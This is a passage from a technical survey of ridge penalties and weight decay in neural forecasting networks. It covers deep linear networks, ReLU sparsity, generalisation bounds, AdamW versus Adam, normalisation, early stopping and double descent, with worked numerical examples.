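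*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) uses a simplified classification model to give the intuition that, for the same weight norm, low-rank matrices pass a larger signal through repeated multiplication. The paper also found that low-rank solutions can reach a lower training loss and still be worse classifiers after normalisation. Experiments on regression networks in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) suggest that the low-rank preference depends on the penalty. The researchers tried weight-decay strengths of 0, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 on SGEMM, a dataset of running times for matrix multiplication on graphics chips. Only the largest aligned the weights with the features they act on, a pattern that implies low-rank layers.

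### A single outcome

Most forecasting networks have one output, including the unemployment network of Chi and colleagues. The matrix $A$ is then a single row of coefficients, $\beta^\top$. Its only singular value is its length $\lVert\beta\rVert$, and its rank is 1 unless every coefficient is zero. A preference for low rank therefore doesn't favour one nonzero set of coefficients over another. Chi and colleagues point out that linear networks with more layers "will shrink differently", and we can use the formula to work out how.

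What follows is a derivation from the formula, not a result that Wang and colleagues state. With one output, the penalty is $\lambda L\lVert\beta\rVert^{2/L}$. Its gradient at any nonzero $\beta$ is

$$2\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^{2/L-2}\,\beta .$$

An ordinary ridge penalty of strength $\mu$ has gradient $2\mu\beta$. The two agree when

$$\mu=\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^{2/L-2},$$

so any nonzero stationary point of the deep problem is also a stationary point of ordinary ridge with strength $\mu$. If the loss is convex in the forecast, as squared error and the quantile loss are, ridge has only one such point. Every nonzero solution of the deep linear network is therefore one that plain ridge could have produced with a suitable penalty. Extra linear layers change the strength that a given $\lambda$ stands for, and they can set all the coefficients to zero at once, but they add no new nonzero forecasts.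 One unit per hidden layer is enough for all of this, so the result doesn't depend on a wide network.

Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, reached the same ridge form by solving for the weights directly, in a model that also allows random noise in the hidden units.

An example with one predictor shows the size of the effect. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(\beta-b)^2$, where $b$ is the least-squares coefficient, and let $\lambda=0.1$. The best $\beta$ at each depth is:

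| Least-squares coefficient $b$ | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.33 | 9.80 | 9.91 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |

At depth 1, the penalty shrinks every coefficient to five sixths of its size. At depth 2, it subtracts 0.2 from each, as the lasso does. At depth 3, it barely shrinks a large coefficient and sets a small one to zero. For $b=1$, the effective ridge strengths at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0.100, 0.125 and 0.139, so comparing depths at a fixed $\lambda$ also means comparing different amounts of shrinkage. Changing the units of the outcome doesn't affect the share of a coefficient that plain ridge keeps, but it does affect the share kept by a deeper network. If the forecaster measures the outcome in tenths of a percentage point instead of whole points, $b$ rises from 0.3 to 3 and the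 share kept at depth 2 rises from 33 to 93 per cent.

The depth-3 column also contains a jump. As $b$ falls to about 0.598, the best $\beta$ declines smoothly to 0.30, and then it drops to zero. For any $\lambda$, the best solution at depth 3 either keeps at least half of $b$ or is zero. At any depth $L$ above 2, the minimum nonzero share is $(L-2)/(L-1)$. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) gives an approximation that helps to explain this. For a deep linear network with a single output, it approximates the penalty by $L+2\ln\lVert\beta\rVert$. The first term is a fixed penalty on any nonzero forecast, and a small coefficient doesn't reduce the loss enough to offset it.

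The jump could matter when the signal is weak. In the earlier weak-signal example, the best ridge penalty keeps only about 4 per cent of the least-squares coefficient along an average observed direction. A three-layer linear network can't do that if all the observed directions have the same singular value, because the one-predictor calculation then carries over unchanged. It would have to either shrink too little or return the naive forecast. Returning the naive forecast would lose little here, since even the best ridge model barely improved on it.

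At depth 2 there is no jump, but a large enough penalty still sets every coefficient to zero. With summed squared errors, this happens once $\lambda$ reaches $\lVert X^\top y\rVert$. Ziyin and colleagues give the equivalent condition for averaged errors and allow each layer its own penalty strength, so the geometric mean of the two strengths replaces $\lambda$.

### What the penalty does to ReLU units

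With a nonlinear activation the penalty can change the shape of the forecasting function as well as its scale. One hidden unit contributes $v\,a(w^\top x+b)$ to the forecast, where $w$ holds its weights on the predictors and $v$ is its output weight. For the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A unit therefore computes the same function if $w$ and $b$ double and $v$ halves. The penalty leaves out the bias $b$, so the argument for two weights applies again:

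$$\sum_k\big(v_k^2+\lVert w_k\rVert^2\big)\;\ge\;2\sum_k|v_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert .$$

If each $w_k$ has length 1, the right-hand side is twice the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025) use this form, without the factor of 2, in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*. A ridge penalty on both layers thus acts like a lasso on whole units and favours functions that need few of them.

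This effect disappears in a random-feature model, whose hidden weights never change. Suppose that ten hidden units are identical and the forecast requires a total output weight of 1. The squared penalty is 1 if one unit carries all the weight, but only 0.1 if each of the ten has a weight of 0.1, so the penalty favours spreading the weight across units. When the hidden weights are also trained and penalised, both solutions have the same penalty at their best scaling, so neither is favoured. Ridge results for frozen features therefore don't apply to a trained network, even one with the same architecture.

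A network can be sparse in units without being sparse in predictors. The length $\lVert w_k\rVert$ penalises a unit's weights on the predictors as ridge does, so a network with only one active unit can still use all 130 macroeconomic series. The lasso on units is therefore compatible with Chi and colleagues' preference for keeping most predictors.

### Functions that vary in few directions

A forecast may depend on many predictors through only one combination of them, such as an index of financial conditions that raises expected unemployment once it passes some level. Parkinson and colleagues studied when the penalty favours functions of this kind. They placed extra linear layers between the predictors and a single ReLU layer. The extra layers don't enlarge the set of functions the network can produce, so any change in which function is favoured comes from the penalty alone.

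The linear layers multiply into one matrix $W$, and the result for linear networks applies to that matrix. With a total of $L$ layers, penalising all of them amounts to penalising the output weights by their squares and $W$ by its singular values raised to the power $2/(L-1)$. The penalty therefore prefers a low-rank $W$, which lets through only a few combinations of the predictors. The authors call the number of directions in which a function varies its index rank, $r$. If $R_L$ is the cost divided by the number of layers, their bounds include

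$$R_2(f)^{2/L}\;\le\;R_L(f)\;\le\;r^{(L-2)/L}\,R_2(f)^{2/L},$$

and $R_L(f)$ approaches $r$ as linear layers accumulate. Unlike the rank of $A$, the index rank can exceed 1 when there is only one outcome.

In a small example from the paper, the outcome is 0 at the origin and 1 at two points on the unit circle, both slightly above the horizontal axis, one on the left and one on the right. A V-shaped function that rises with horizontal distance from the origin fits all three points and varies in one direction. Without linear layers, the exact fit with the smallest penalty instead uses a separate unit for each of the two points on the circle and varies in two directions. If those points are 20 degrees above the axis, its penalty is 2.00, compared with 2.13 for the V-shaped function. Adding linear layers reverses the ranking. The paper's bound guarantees that, with 11 or more layers in total,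 the fit with the smallest penalty has a root-mean-square slope above 0.1 in only one direction.

Too many layers can make the preference too strong. Another example has 32 observations from a function that varies in two directions and has a two-layer cost of 2. A function of one direction can also fit all 32, but only by oscillating wildly, which gives it an estimated two-layer cost of 287.5. By the bounds above, its $L$-layer cost is $287.5^{2/L}$, while that of the true function never exceeds 2. The true function therefore has the lower cost up to 16 layers, but with more layers the penalty can favour the oscillating one.

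The experiments used 20 predictors and outcomes that depended on 1, 2 or 5 directions, with various amounts of noise. Depth and penalty strength were chosen on a validation set. Networks with linear layers needed fewer observations to approach the lowest possible error than a two-layer network whose penalty was tuned in the same way, and they recovered the relevant directions more accurately. In these experiments, no trained network used too few directions, at depths up to 9. The conditions were favourable because the data had exactly the structure that linear layers favour. Additional ReLU layers brought neither benefit in a similar test.

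### Deep ReLU networks

No formula like the one for linear networks exists for a fully connected network with several ReLU layers. The best-understood case is a very deep network, for which Jacot (2022) showed in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* that the minimum penalty per layer needed to represent a function lies between two generalisations of rank. The lower bound, the Jacobian rank, is the largest number of independent directions in which the outputs respond to a small change in the inputs. The upper bound, the bottleneck rank, is the smallest number of intermediate variables through which the function can be computed.

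The upper limit comes from a simple construction. If a function can be computed through $k$ intermediate variables, a few layers can compute those variables and a few more can turn them into the outputs. The layers in between copy the $k$ numbers, which requires $k$ weights of 1 per layer. As the network gets deeper, these copying layers account for most of the total penalty.

Jacot also found that a very deep network at its global minimum underestimates the true rank, because a function of rank 1 can fit any finite dataset. The depth at which this becomes a problem grows with the number of observations. In an experiment in the 2023 paper, deeper networks settled on lower ranks when trained on data of true rank 2 with a penalty strength of 0.001. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and the weights went to zero.

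For a single outcome, both of these ranks equal 1 for every non-constant function, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, so they can't distinguish a forecast based on one index from one based on fifty. The next term in the expansion of the cost, which Jacot interprets as a measure of regularity, can still distinguish them. For a single outcome, this term is at least twice the logarithm of the function's steepest slope. Among functions that fit equally well, the penalty on a very deep network should therefore discourage steep ones, but this lower bound doesn't fully determine which functions the penalty favours.

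Ongie and Parhi showed more generally that, at any depth $L$, multiplying a function by a positive number $c$ multiplies the minimum penalty needed to represent it by $c^{2/L}$. At depth 3, halving a function therefore leaves 63 per cent of its minimum penalty. If the minimum penalty were convex, at most 50 per cent would remain, because half a function is the average of the function and zero, and the zero function has a minimum penalty of zero. The same argument rules out convexity at any depth above 2.

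They also proved that, with at least two inputs and two outputs, the set of functions whose minimum penalty per layer is no more than 1 is not convex. A linear example is a pair of matrices, one passing on only the first input and the other only the second. At depth 3, each has a minimum penalty per layer of 1, but their average has one of 1.26, so it falls outside the set. At depth 2, the average would have a minimum of exactly 1. This second result doesn't apply to functions with one output, though the minimum penalty is still nonconvex.

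Depth also changes which functions a network can represent with a finite penalty. A three-layer network can represent a pyramid over two or more predictors, a function that peaks at the origin and falls to zero on every side, with a finite penalty. Ongie and Parhi note that no two-layer network can do so, even in the limit of infinite width. They leave open whether each further layer enlarges the set of functions that can be represented with a finite penalty in the same way.

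The theory allows the hidden layers to be as wide as necessary. For $n$ observations, $n^2$ units per hidden layer are always enough to reach the lowest penalised loss. With 240 monthly observations that is 57,600 units, compared with at most 8 in the unemployment networks. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but in a narrow network both the limited width and the penalty can restrict the forecast.

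### Guarantees on forecast error

The representation cost describes which function the penalty prefers, but a forecaster also needs to know how large that function's error will be on new data. One line of theory bounds the gap between training and test error by the size of the weights. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, review a bound proportional to

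$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2\,L\,\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2}{n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest length of any observation's list of predictors. The number of parameters doesn't appear, so an overparameterised network with small weights can have a small bound.

The results are less encouraging for a monthly series. With 130 standardised predictors, $B^2$ is at least 130. For a three-layer network with $\lVert W_i\rVert_F=1$ in every layer and 240 months of data, the expression is about 1.3 before constants. A bound of that size is useless if the loss lies between 0 and 1. Ledent and colleagues obtain better bounds for networks whose weight matrices have low rank, but these require a sample size proportional to the width, the rank and the square of the depth. Even with rank 1 and three layers, taking the 130 predictors as the width gives a sample size of 1,170, again before constants and logarithms.

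These bounds also assume independent observations, which monthly economic data are not. The 2026 review *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* adds that bounds based on weight norms don't seem to explain why networks succeed in practice, and that the proven links between weight decay and low rank come from idealised settings. The bounds show that a network with many parameters need not overfit, but they are too loose to help choose a penalty strength when there are only a few hundred observations.

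Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, obtained a sharper result for a network made of many small ReLU networks side by side, whose outputs are summed to give the forecast. Rescaling the layers of each small network turns the ridge penalty into a penalty on the size of that network's contribution, raised to the power $2/L$. At $L=2$ this is the lasso on units, and at greater depth it favours using few of the small networks even more strongly. The error guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of small networks grows, so the model can be arbitrarily overparameterised and the forecaster only has to tune $\lambda$.

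Their guarantee improves with depth. For one predictor and a class of functions whose smoothness varies from place to place, it bounds the squared error by a term that shrinks as a power of $n$, plus a constant that falls exponentially with depth. For the class they label $m=1$, no method can achieve a power better than 0.80 in the worst case, and methods that are linear in the outcomes, such as ridge on fixed features, can't do better than 0.75. Zhang and Wang's formula gives the penalised network a power of

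$$\frac{4(1-2/L)}{5-2/L},$$

which is 0.31 at depth 3 and exceeds 0.75 only beyond depth 26. Doubling the sample would reduce this part of the bound by 19 per cent at depth 3, against 43 per cent at the best possible rate. A shallow network may well do better than its guarantee, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to a well-tuned linear smoother.

With many predictors, the choice of function class matters more than the depth. Parkinson and colleagues quote the best possible rates at which worst-case error falls with sample size $n$ for functions with smoothness $s$. The rate is $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ for a general function of $d$ predictors and $n^{-2s/(2s+r)}$ for one that varies in only $r$ directions. With $s=2$ and 130 predictors, the error for a general function falls as $n^{-0.03}$, so doubling the sample reduces it by about 2 per cent. If the function depends on only one direction,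 the error falls as $n^{-0.80}$. No penalty can make a general function of 130 variables learnable from 240 months of data, so any success must come from simpler structure in the data. Penalised two-layer networks can achieve the faster rate, so extra linear layers could improve only the constant in front of it.

Zhang and Wang also assume independent normal noise and measure the error at the predictor values in the training data. But a forecaster needs accuracy in a new month, whose predictors may lie outside the range of the sample.

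### Solutions that training may not reach

Zhang and Wang's guarantee and most of the results on representation cost describe the lowest point of the penalised loss, but training may stop somewhere else. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, note that gradient descent avoids points that aren't global minima when the network has one linear hidden layer. With more hidden layers, the penalised loss can have several local minima, each with a different rank. Wang and Jacot studied filling in the missing entries of a matrix, where randomly initialised gradient descent has some chance of ending at any of these minima. Noise from training on randomly chosen observations can move the network to a lower rank but not to a higher one, though they warn that the wait for such a move can be extremely long.

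A forecasting network with one output has fewer possible ranks, but the problem remains. Ziyin and colleagues proved that, for a linear network with two or more hidden layers, setting all weights to zero is always a local minimum of the penalised loss, however strong the signal. Without the penalty, every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum.

In the one-predictor example at depth 3, with $b=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the best coefficient is 0.78. Its penalised loss is 0.28, compared with 0.50 at zero. Suppose that all three weights start from the same positive value and training follows the gradient in very small steps. The weights grow until the coefficient reaches 0.78 if that value is above about 0.20, but below this they shrink to zero and the network makes the naive forecast, despite its higher loss. Ziyin and colleagues found that common ways of choosing starting weights can cause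 a deep network to shrink to zero in this way, especially when the predictors are only weakly related to the outcome.

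## How training applies the penalty

Gradient descent lowers the penalised loss in small steps. Each step moves every weight against the slope of the loss in that weight, by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Let $\mathcal L$ be the training loss without the penalty. A penalty of $\lambda w^2$ has slope $2\lambda w$, so the step is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\eta\Big(\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w}+2\lambda w\Big)=(1-2\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w}.$$

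At each step, the penalty multiplies the weight by $1-2\eta\lambda$, and the data term adds an adjustment. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the factor is 0.998. If a weight has no effect on the training loss, its data term is zero, and 1,000 steps shrink it to $0.998^{1000}$ of its starting size, or about 13.5 per cent. A weight that does affect the loss settles where the two terms balance. For the one-predictor loss $\tfrac12(\beta-b)^2$, it settles at $b/(1+2\lambda)$, the same five sixths of $b$ as before.

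The toy model has four coefficients but only three months of data, so the coefficients can change along one direction without affecting the fit. Without a penalty, gradient descent never moves them along that direction, and any random starting value there stays in the forecast for month 4. The penalty shrinks that value at every step. In a network that can fit its training data exactly, the data term keeps the weights close to those that give an exact fit, while a small penalty moves them among these exact fits towards a smaller sum of squared weights.

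Weight decay in its original form sets the shrinkage factor directly to $1-\delta$. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, point out that the equivalent ridge penalty then depends on the learning rate $\eta$; in the scaling used here, it is $\lambda=\delta/(2\eta)$. Cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 while keeping $\delta$ at 0.002 therefore raises $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.

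### Adam and AdamW

Adam, a widely used training method, rescales the step for each weight separately. It keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the weight's gradient and another, $\hat v$, of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with large gradients and weights with small ones then move at similar speeds. Loshchilov and Hutter's alternative, AdamW, takes the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks the weights in a separate operation, called decoupled weight decay. With $\kappa$ for its decay coefficient and $\epsilon$ for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the two rules are:

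| Method | Gradient that enters $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with a ridge penalty | $\partial\mathcal L/\partial w+2\lambda w$ | $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ |
| AdamW | $\partial\mathcal L/\partial w$ | $w\leftarrow(1-\eta\kappa)\,w-\eta\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ |

Under the first rule, Adam divides the penalty's gradient along with the data gradient. If two weights of size 1 have data gradients of about 10 and 0.1, a penalty with $\lambda=0.001$ adds 0.002 to both gradients. After the division this is 0.0002 for the first weight and 0.02 for the second, so the penalty shrinks the second a hundred times as fast. If a weight has no effect on the training loss, its whole gradient is $2\lambda w$. Adam divides this by roughly its own size, so the weight initially moves towards zero by about $\eta$ per step whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or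 0.0001. AdamW shrinks all these weights by the same fraction.

Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no single ridge coefficient reproduces the steps of decoupled decay when the method scales each weight's update differently, so a value of $\lambda$ from one rule has no equivalent in the other. If the divisor for weight $i$ stayed fixed at $s_i$, AdamW would act like a ridge penalty of strength $\kappa s_i/2$ on that weight. With $\kappa=0.1$, the two weights above would have penalties of 0.5 and 0.005. In practice, the divisors change during training.

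The two rules can even end at different solutions. If Adam with a ridge penalty converges, it should stop where the penalised loss is flat, as gradient descent does. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) analysed AdamW with the full dataset used in every step. They proved that, under standard conditions on its settings, any point it converges to is a stationary point of the unpenalised loss, subject to the limit that no weight exceeds $1/\kappa$ in size. In the one-predictor example with $b=1$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the limit is 10, so AdamW would return the unpenalised coefficient of 1, whereas ridge with $\lambda=0.1$ returns 0.83. In an overparameterised network, every exact fit with all its weights inside the limit is such a stationary point, so the theorem gives no reason to expect AdamW to find the smallest one. The result matters for forecasters because a few hundred months of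 data easily fit into a single step. It doesn't cover training on random subsets of the data, where the gradients keep fluctuating.

Even within AdamW, the same coefficient can produce different amounts of decay. Loshchilov and Hutter's version doesn't multiply the decay by the base learning rate, while the version in the table does. With a coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the first removes 10 per cent of a weight per step (before any learning-rate schedule) and the second removes 0.01 per cent. In many software libraries, "weight decay" has also referred to a ridge penalty inside Adam, which adds to the confusion.

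In Loshchilov and Hutter's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Adam's best results with a ridge penalty were about as good as those without one. AdamW's test error was about 15 per cent lower than Adam's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, also found that decay did better than a ridge penalty wherever the two differed. Both papers used image classifiers, and Loshchilov and Hutter asked for tests on other tasks. Their results give forecasters a reason to try both rules, but are not evidence that AdamW forecasts better from a short monthly series.

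### Networks with normalisation layers

Many networks include normalisation layers, which rescale the input to each unit's activation function. Batch normalisation subtracts the input's average over a batch of observations, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a trainable gain and offset. If all of a unit's incoming weights double, the input and its standard deviation also double, so the unit's output stays the same.

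Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed that with this scale invariance, $\lambda$ has no influence on which function is best, because training can always lower the penalty by shrinking the weights without changing the function. The penalty still affects the speed of training, because smaller weights raise the effective learning rate. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the effective rate for the direction of a weight vector $w$ is $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$, so halving the weights quadruples it. Under Adam, the effective rate is $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$, so halving the weights only doubles it.

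Gradient noise lengthens the weight vector and the penalty shortens it, and under gradient descent the two effects balance at a length proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$. The effective learning rate is $\eta$ divided by the squared length, so it is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Van Laarhoven's paper gives it as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but the corrected form also fits the paper's own finding that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to $\lambda$.

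Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on a 32-layer image classifier. They trained it without decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled its weights to match the lengths of those in a network trained with decay. Each rescaling left the classifier's predictions unchanged, yet training this way recovered almost all of decay's benefit. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) attributes part of AdamW's advantage to a related effect, arguing that decoupled decay evens out how fast different layers learn, while a ridge penalty inside Adam disrupts that balance.

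The shrinkage results for linear models and the representation costs of deep networks apply only if shrinking the weights changes the function the model computes. They hold for the plain forecasting network defined at the start, which has no normalisation layers. In a network with normalisation layers, they can apply only to layers not followed by normalisation, typically the output layer.

### Exempt parameters and standardised predictors

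Besides biases, modellers usually exempt the gains and offsets of normalisation layers from the penalty. Van Laarhoven did so, and reported that penalising them made no difference in preliminary tests. Some developers of language models also exempt embeddings, the lists of learned numbers that represent words.

For a forecaster, the most important parameter to exempt from the penalty is the output constant. Suppose that unemployment averages 6 per cent and the model is just a constant. With averaged squared errors and $\lambda=0.1$, penalising the constant lowers the forecast to $6/1.1$, or 5.45 per cent, only because the average is not zero. The same pull towards zero matters in tests on stock returns.

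The weights on the predictors raise a similar problem with units. An interest rate of 5 per cent can enter the data as 5 or as 0.05. Entering it as 0.05 requires a coefficient 100 times as large for the same forecast, which makes the penalty on it 10,000 times as large. For a single centred predictor with a standard deviation of 1, observed over 240 months, a penalty of 24 on the summed loss keeps 91 per cent of the least-squares coefficient. If a change of units reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, the same penalty keeps 0.1 per cent.

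Standardising each predictor, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, keeps the penalty from depending on the predictor's units. The mean and standard deviation should be calculated only from months available when the forecast is made.

### Early stopping as a ridge penalty

Modellers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, usually when the error on a validation sample starts to rise. In a linear model, early stopping shrinks the coefficients much as ridge does. Let $s_j=d_j^2/n$ be the mean squared value of the predictor combination $v_j$, and take the averaged squared error without a penalty. Each gradient step multiplies the gap between the coefficient along $v_j$ and its least-squares value by $1-2\eta s_j$. Starting from zero, the share of the least-squares coefficient reached after $t$ steps ($t$ counts steps here, not months) is

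$$1-(1-2\eta s_j)^t\;\approx\;1-e^{-2\eta t s_j},$$

where the approximation holds for small steps. Ridge on the same averaged loss keeps the share $s_j/(s_j+\lambda)$. In weak directions the two shares are close to $2\eta t s_j$ and $s_j/\lambda$, which are equal when

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{2\eta t}.$$

A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.01 thus resemble a penalty of 0.05. The match is only approximate in stronger directions, as the toy data show for $\lambda=1$ on the summed loss and the corresponding stopping time:

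| Method | Share kept, strong direction | Share kept, each weaker direction | Average forecast | Squared bias plus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Early stopping | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, bounded how much worse early stopping can be than ridge when training steps are infinitely small. The expected squared error of its coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge at the matched penalty, whatever the predictors. The same bound holds for forecasts of new observations, on average over true coefficients with no preferred direction. If the modeller tunes both methods, early stopping is at most 22 per cent worse on average. In the paper's simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 predictors, it was 0.4 per cent worse.

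Because early stopping shrinks the weights much as a ridge penalty does, comparing an early-stopped run at $\lambda=0$ with a penalised run understates the effect of shrinkage. For a direction with $s_j=0.05$ and the same thousand steps, adding an explicit penalty of 0.005 lowers the share kept from 63 to 61 per cent. After full convergence, the same penalty would lower it from 100 to 91 per cent. The penalty that does best on a validation sample therefore depends on how long training lasts.

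Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, worked out when combining early stopping with a ridge penalty helps. If the true coefficients have no preferred direction, stopping early lowers the average error when $\lambda$ is below its best value, provided that the learning rate doesn't decay too fast. Stopping early never helps when $\lambda$ is at or above that value. In their simulation with 40 observations and 100 predictors, the best penalty was about 0.31. Runs with penalties of 0 and 0.06, stopped at the right moment, had errors similar to that of a run trained to convergence with the best penalty.

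The equivalence between early stopping and the ridge penalty is weaker for a neural network, because training normally starts from random weights. Early stopping keeps the weights near those starting values, while the penalty pulls them towards zero.

### Weight decay as an aid to optimisation

Research on large models increasingly treats weight decay as a way to steer training. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) calls it "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Part of the evidence comes from image classifiers that used different learning rates earlier in training. They ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and hence the same penalised loss, but had different test errors, so a low penalised loss was not enough to explain good predictions.

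Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, argues that when training examples far outnumber weights, overfitting is unlikely and constant decay pulls the weights away from the minimum of the loss. For a loss of $\tfrac a2(w-c)^2$, gradient descent with constant decay settles at $ac/(a+\kappa)$ instead of $c$. Apte therefore weakens the decay as the learning rate falls. With this change, language models with 73 to 932 million parameters reached the same validation loss in 22 to 29 per cent fewer steps.

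The usual claim that weight decay stabilises training also needs qualifying. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, trained small networks on 5,000 images and tracked the steepest curvature of the loss. In standard theory, gradient descent becomes unstable when this curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In fully connected networks, strong decay held the curvature at about 80, below the threshold of about 100. The loss still rose and fell from step to step, so the low curvature didn't mean that training was stable.

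Apte's argument depends on having plenty of data. Those language models were trained on about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) per active parameter, while the largest unemployment network starts with about 0.2 months per parameter. With so few observations, $c$ is a noisy estimate, and ridge's pull away from it adds bias but reduces variance. If the decay faded to zero, enough training steps would bring back the unpenalised fit. D'Angelo and colleagues' explanation for image classifiers also relies on a classification loss that keeps falling as the weights grow, whereas squared error has a minimum at finite weights in an ordinary regression.

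Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write that decay has traditionally served to limit overfitting when training passes over the data many times, but mainly helps optimisation when training makes a single pass over a huge dataset. They also cite evidence that language models trained repeatedly on the same data benefit from stronger decay. A forecasting network trained for hundreds of passes over the same 240 months fits the many-pass case. The learning rate can still affect its forecasts, so comparing penalty strengths at a single learning rate may partly measure how well that rate suits each penalty.

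## Controlled experiments with different penalty strengths

In the formulas for linear models, the best ridge penalty removes the double-descent peak. To test whether this also happens in trained networks, researchers train a model on the same data with several penalty strengths and compare the errors on new cases. Early experiments used small regressions and image classifiers. The largest recent ones use language models, which forecast the next word of a text.

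### Removing the double-descent peak

An unpenalised regression with 500 predictors forecasts worse with 500 observations than with 250, because 500 observations put it at the interpolation threshold. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that extra observations can't worsen forecasts at the best $\lambda$ if the predictors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Their theorem covers every sample size and every set of true coefficients, while the formulas of Hastie and colleagues describe large samples.

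The proof is short. On the summed loss, the best penalty is $p\sigma^2/r^2$ whatever the sample size, and the excess error at that penalty is the expected value of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\sigma^2}{d_j^2+p\sigma^2/r^2}.$$

An extra observation can raise the singular values $d_j$ but never lower them, so no term in the sum can grow. In the paper's example, with 500 predictors, $r^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the best $\lambda$ is 125. At any larger $\lambda$, the error also falls steadily as observations are added, so in this setting a penalty that is too strong is safer than one that is too weak.

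The theorem requires noise of constant variance. Nakkiran and colleagues gave a counterexample in which 98 per cent of observations involve only a first predictor and have an outcome of exactly 1. The other 2 per cent involve only a second predictor and have an outcome of 20 or −20 at random. Even with the best $\lambda$ for each sample size, the excess error rises from about 0.16 to 0.18 when the sample grows from one observation to two. It rises because the second observation makes a noisy case more likely to appear in the sample, and the same $\lambda$ applies to both predictors. Economic data can resemble this when most months are calm and a few crisis months are extremely noisy.

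A second theorem concerns model size. It assumes that the forecaster sees only some random combinations of the relevant predictors, and that each added combination captures more of the signal. If $\lambda$ is set to its best value for each model size, adding combinations never raises the expected error. The best $\lambda$ falls as the model grows, because the signal in the missing combinations acts as noise and a larger model misses less of it.

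The experiments extend these results to more complex cases. In a simulation with 30 predictors, half of them with ten times the variance of the others, the error without a penalty peaked twice as the sample grew, near 15 and 30 observations. With a tuned penalty, the error fell throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues then trained a random-feature model to classify small pictures of clothing, varying first the number of pictures and then the number of hidden units. In both tests, the error peaked when the penalty was weak but not when it was set to the best strength.

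One experiment varied only the width of a five-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images. The error at the best penalty was "largely monotonic" in width, and different widths needed different values of $\lambda$. These results apply to the best available penalty, which a forecaster has to estimate.

### When error dips twice

Searching for that penalty is harder if the error has more than one low point. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, showed how this can arise. Take a linear model with independent predictors and many more observations than predictors, and let $s_j$ be the variance of predictor $j$. On the averaged loss, the excess error is approximately

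$$\sum_j\left[s_j\beta_j^2\Big(\frac{\lambda}{s_j+\lambda}\Big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}\Big)^2\right].$$

The first part, bias, grows with $\lambda$, while the second, variance, shrinks. Each predictor therefore has its own best penalty, $\sigma^2/(n\beta_j^2)$. If these penalties are far apart, the total error can fall, rise and fall again as $\lambda$ increases.

One of the paper's examples has two predictors. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 1.5, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.15 and a coefficient of 10. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 200, the predictors explain about 2 per cent of the variance, and the formula gives these errors:

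| Penalty strength | Excess error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.025 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 3.29 |
| 0.7 | 3.19 |
| Without limit | 4.50 |
| 0.89 on the first predictor, 0.02 on the second | 2.12 |

A forecaster who started with a strong penalty and weakened it until the error stopped falling would settle at 0.7 and miss the better value. Giving each predictor its own penalty does far better than any single penalty, but in this example standardising the predictors has the same effect. Both coefficients become 1.5, the best penalty for both predictors is 0.89, and the second dip in the error disappears.

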